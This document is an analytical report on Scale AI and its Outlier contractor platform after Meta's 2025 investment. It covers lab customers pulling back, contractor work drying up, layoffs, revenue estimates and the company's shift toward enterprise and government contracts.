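Surge was also profitable and had grown without outside investors, perhaps partly because its staff was small. It earned more revenue than Scale with about a tenth of the employees. Sacra puts Surge's headcount at about 130 in mid-2025, while Contrary Research's figures imply about 1,400 at Scale. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of Scale's employees worked on software and government contracts.

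## What happened to customers and to Outlier's work after the Meta deal

In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale. Within about a week, journalists reported that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, which all compete with Meta in AI, were pulling back from Scale. If Scale and Outlier depended heavily on a few labs, a pullback should have reduced Scale's revenue and left contractors without work.

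### The terms of the deal

Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale. That values the whole company at about $29.2 billion, consistent with the "over $29 billion" Scale announced. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale also expected the agreement to "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta. Some articles give the price as $14.8 billion, a figure from before the deal was final.

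Alexandr Wang left to run AI at Meta and took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board.

The price was about 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue, but it gave Scale little protection against losing customers. The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* reported that the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders. If part of the price was an advance payment for data, as Albergotti reported, Scale may have owed Meta work that its shareholders had been paid for.

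### Why rival labs were worried

A lab's data orders show what its models do badly and what it wants to build next. Google's manuals for Bulba, for instance, described Bard's weaknesses. Scale also handles early-stage tools and internal research, according to BitDegree's account of the Reuters report on Google's plans. Garrett Lord, who runs the competitor Handshake, compared the situation to a carmaker letting a rival into its factory to watch it work. *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) quotes Lord and reports that people inside Scale worried that Meta might gain access to past projects. Most contracts required Scale to delete the data once a project ended.

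Scale said nothing had changed for its other customers. Droege called it "unequivocally, an independent company". In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), he said that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no "preferential access". A spokesperson said Meta had no voting power, according to CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025).

These assurances cover Meta's formal rights, but they don't resolve the problem that Wang was leading AI work at a rival of Scale's customers while sitting on Scale's board. Sina Finance described him as Scale's chairman in December 2026. Directors normally learn who a company's big customers are and roughly what they spend, even if they never see project files. Nobody has reported that Meta obtained a competitor's data this way. Even a lab that didn't expect a leak had reason to leave, though, because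 moving its orders was fairly easy and exposing its plans could do it serious harm. A source told Platformer that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to stop using it.

### Which customers pulled back

Google was the biggest loss and had supplied about 17% of Scale's revenue in 2024. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties and had already spoken to Scale's competitors. Nguyen writes that Google itself announced the split, but this seems to misread the Reuters story. Google did not answer Nolan's request for comment for *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (2025).

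Google paused work including projects codenamed "Genesis" and "Beetle Crown", according to AllMind AI's *Meta's Scale AI deal has clients like Google halting projects*, an automated summary of a Business Insider report. The pauses show that Google's retreat was already affecting contractors' work, but they don't show that Google cancelled these projects or stopped all its others.

Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI did not want to "ice the ecosystem" whenever a supplier was acquired, and Nolan reported that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. But days later an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. According to Fortune, the spokesperson said that the wind-down had begun before the deal and that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. OpenAI also denied leaving for fear that Meta would learn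 its secrets, according to Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

The Meta deal probably didn't cause OpenAI's exit, though it may have hastened it. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the split, but Forbes and Reuters had separately reported that it began pulling back months earlier. Friar's remarks also fit a slow wind-down, since a company can keep working with a supplier while giving it less to do.

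The best evidence about xAI comes from three contractors on Project Xylophone, the voice project, who told Business Insider that their work had stopped since the deal. xAI had other projects at Scale, which may have continued. Microsoft's retreat is the least certain of the four. Reuters reported that Microsoft was pulling back, but no named project, public statement or sum of money supports this.

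### What contractors described

The contractors who spoke to Business Insider in June 2025 had little or nothing left to do. Nguyen reports that some had empty dashboards. One lost access overnight to several projects that had appeared as inactive or on hold. Another, who had worked on Google tasks, said that work "may have dried up almost completely" but had already been "extremely scarce", which hints that the decline began before the deal.

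A later Business Insider report, *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, drew on five current and former contractors and internal correspondence. They described pay cuts, less work and long unpaid training before new projects, and said people were increasingly leaving the platform. Activity in Outlier's main internal chatroom had also dropped. This drop is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on who agreed to an interview, though people may post less for reasons other than a lack of work. An automated summary from AllMind AI, which is weaker evidence, mentions rates on the platform falling from $50 to $15.

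These samples are tiny. Scale had hundreds of thousands of contributors in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a written summary of an interview with Droege. Contractors who have lost their work also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are still busy. The interviews are better evidence about particular projects, because a pause affects everyone assigned to the project. Three people describing the same pause on Xylophone is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show how much work was left on Outlier as a whole.

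Scale's executives described a healthy business. "We've grown every single month since the deal happened," Droege said that September in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). His statement and the contractors' accounts can both be true, because losses on a freelance platform fall very unevenly across workers.

Suppose a lab that accounts for 10% of Scale's revenue leaves. A biologist who worked 20 hours a week, all on that lab's project, now has no work unless another customer wants biology, while a Spanish-speaking writer on a Meta project loses no hours. If Scale could spread the loss evenly, a contractor who worked 20 hours a week would now work 18. If Scale then replaces the lost revenue with a government software contract, the biologist still has no work.

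The effects can also reach contractors who keep their projects. If the biologist and others like them apply for the remaining general work, more people compete for it, and Scale can fill its projects at lower pay.

### The July 2025 layoffs and what caused them

In mid-July, a month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 of its roughly 1,400 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. Those 500 people are well under 1% of a network of hundreds of thousands, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work Outlier's freelancers lost. When a project stops, Scale can leave freelancers without tasks instead of dismissing them.

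The layoffs were in the generative AI division, which serves the labs. Droege told staff that Scale had expanded this division "too quickly" and would reorganize it from 16 teams into five, Jackson reports. In the memo, he also blamed "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy" and "shifts in market demand", according to an extract published by OODA Loop. CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment* reported that Scale still planned to add hundreds of people in its business and government divisions in the second half of the year.

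There is evidence for the memo's explanation, over-hiring. Scale was losing money and growing more slowly by the end of 2024, and it had also over-hired before its layoffs in January 2023. But Scale had been planning for $2 billion of revenue in 2025, and a workforce sized for that plan would have looked far too large once Google paused its projects.

The timing points strongly to lost customers. Google had planned to spend more with Scale in 2025, so its sudden retreat is hard to explain without the deal, even though it was already trying to use more suppliers. Scale's competitors also reported a jump in demand. Turing's chief executive claimed $50 million in potential contracts within two weeks, and Lord said that demand at Handshake had tripled "overnight". Both were advertising to Scale's customers at the time, so their numbers may be exaggerated. The open Google Docs may have given labs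 another reason to leave.

A third explanation is that labs wanted more specialists and fewer general workers. This best fits OpenAI, which complained about expertise and turned to Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train models. Scale was also moving toward specialists. Droege said about 15% of its contributors had doctorates and described the new work as "skill capture", in which experts show a model how senior professionals reason.

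Some of what Outlier's contractors went through would probably have happened without the Meta deal, because sudden losses of work and falling pay were a problem across the industry. Mercor gained customers from Scale and had no large investment from Meta to frighten them away. Yet in November 2025 Business Insider reported that Mercor had cut thousands of contractors and reduced pay after the abrupt end of a project called Musen, whose customer was Meta.

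Mercor also couldn't have absorbed most of the people Outlier left idle. It managed just over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, an average of about $50 each.

All three explanations seem to be partly right. The deal best explains why Google and xAI stopped so suddenly, and the shift to specialists explains why OpenAI left. Over-hiring helps explain why Scale had so many employees to cut when the orders stopped.

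### Revenue after June 2025

Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. This is the best available figure, although it comes from the company and isn't exact. Komo's company profile, *What is Scale AI?*, gives about $2 billion, which is almost certainly the forecast from before the deal misreported as actual revenue.

Scale's revenue grew by less than 15% in 2025, the year it lost its largest customer, though its forecast had implied growth of 130%. Even the 15% figure overstates the growth, because Scale's revenue in the second half of 2024 was already about $470 million, equivalent to $940 million a year. Its 2025 revenue was at most about 6% above that pace.

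Forbes also reports that Scale has earned $2.5 billion in its entire history. This is further evidence against the $760 million that some sites give for 2023, since Scale would then have earned about $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2025 alone.

The labs' data orders probably did worse than Scale's total revenue. In September 2025 Droege said that Scale's applications business, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, was bringing in $200 million to $300 million. If that was roughly its revenue for the year, about $700 million to $800 million came from data. Data revenue would then have fallen from 2024 unless applications had earned at least $70 million that year, or at least $170 million if the 2025 figure was $300 million. Scale hasn't published its applications revenue for 2024.

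A fall over the whole year is compatible with the executives' claims. Dennis Cinelli, Scale's finance chief, told CNBC in November 2025 that the data business had grown every month since the deal, but it could still have been smaller than before if it had first dropped sharply. For example, if data revenue had fallen from $70 million a month to $50 million in June and then grown by 3% a month, it would have been about $60 million in December.

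Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reported that Scale reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2025 and signed more than half of the year's contracts in one quarter. The run rate is a third lower than the $1.5 billion reported for the end of 2024, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

### How much Meta still buys

Meta's orders may explain why Scale's revenue held up. Platformer reported that Meta had agreed to increase its spending with Scale dramatically. A multi-year service agreement with Meta contributed to the 2025 revenue, according to PulseAugur's *Scale AI pivots to AI reliability post-Meta deal*, a machine-written summary of the Forbes article. Neither company has published the amount, but an extra $130 million from Meta would account for all of Scale's growth in 2025.

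Meta was still on Scale's customer list in December 2026, but it hadn't become an exclusive customer. Musen shows that Meta was also buying data through Mercor and Alignerr in 2025.

### The turn to companies and government

Scale responded to the loss of the labs by investing more of its money in applications. Cinelli said the applications business doubled its revenue from the first half of 2025 to the second. Forbes lists Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco among its customers, and Faisal adds the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher.

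Government contracts grew even faster. Scale won a $99 million deal with the US Army in August 2025 and a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million in September. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of that contract by May 2026 and awarded Scale another worth $500 million. The September figure was a maximum, so these sums can't be treated as yearly revenue.

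In July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza as its permanent chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that deSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, and that he started on August 10. Scale said at the time that its applications business would overtake its data business within 18 months, or by about January 2028, so data was still the larger business more than a year after the Meta deal.

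It isn't clear how much of the new work reaches Outlier. Scale's defense systems run on classified networks, as Fenkell notes, and Outlier's international freelancers are unlikely to have access to them. Testing software for a hospital or law firm may require experts, but probably fewer than a lab needs to train a new model. DeSouza was more optimistic, saying in Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) that demand for data labeling would keep growing as companies found more uses for AI.

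### Whether Google or OpenAI came back

There is no public confirmation that OpenAI or Google returned. The strongest claim that they did, or never fully left, came from Cinelli, who told CNBC in November 2025 that Scale worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was "still in business with all our customers". Taken literally, that includes OpenAI and Google, though even a small contract with each would make it true. Cinelli would not discuss specific customers, and neither lab answered CNBC's questions.

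CNBC also noted that Scale's website named Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI. Google's absence is weak evidence that it had stopped using Scale, because the public lists omitted Google even when it was Scale's largest customer. OpenAI's absence is stronger evidence, because Scale used to advertise that relationship. It fits the phase-out OpenAI had announced, though OpenAI could still have placed a small or private order.

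Nobody outside the companies knows whether Google has resumed any of the paused projects. It could have done so under codenames without anyone announcing it. Hiring a chief executive from Google Cloud is no evidence either way, because Google Cloud sells services to businesses and doesn't represent the researchers who order training data.

### The job cuts of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which works with AI labs. Scale confirmed the restructuring but not the number of layoffs. Faisal reports that spokesperson Joe Osborne said the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" while reorganizing the team around what labs and businesses now needed.

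Scale had 1,400 employees in early July 2025 and, according to Droege, just over 1,100 that September. Faisal writes that headcount "had fallen" to about 1,300 by the middle of 2026. That is lower than in July 2025 but higher than in September, so Scale was hiring again by mid-2026. The December cuts targeted the data business while the company as a whole had been growing.

Faisal links the cuts to labs doing more of their data work themselves and asking for more specialized evaluation, which would reduce orders no matter who owned Scale. Lower sales to Meta's competitors would lead to similar cuts. Osborne's statement fits either explanation, and Scale has not said whether the labs' orders fell in 2026.
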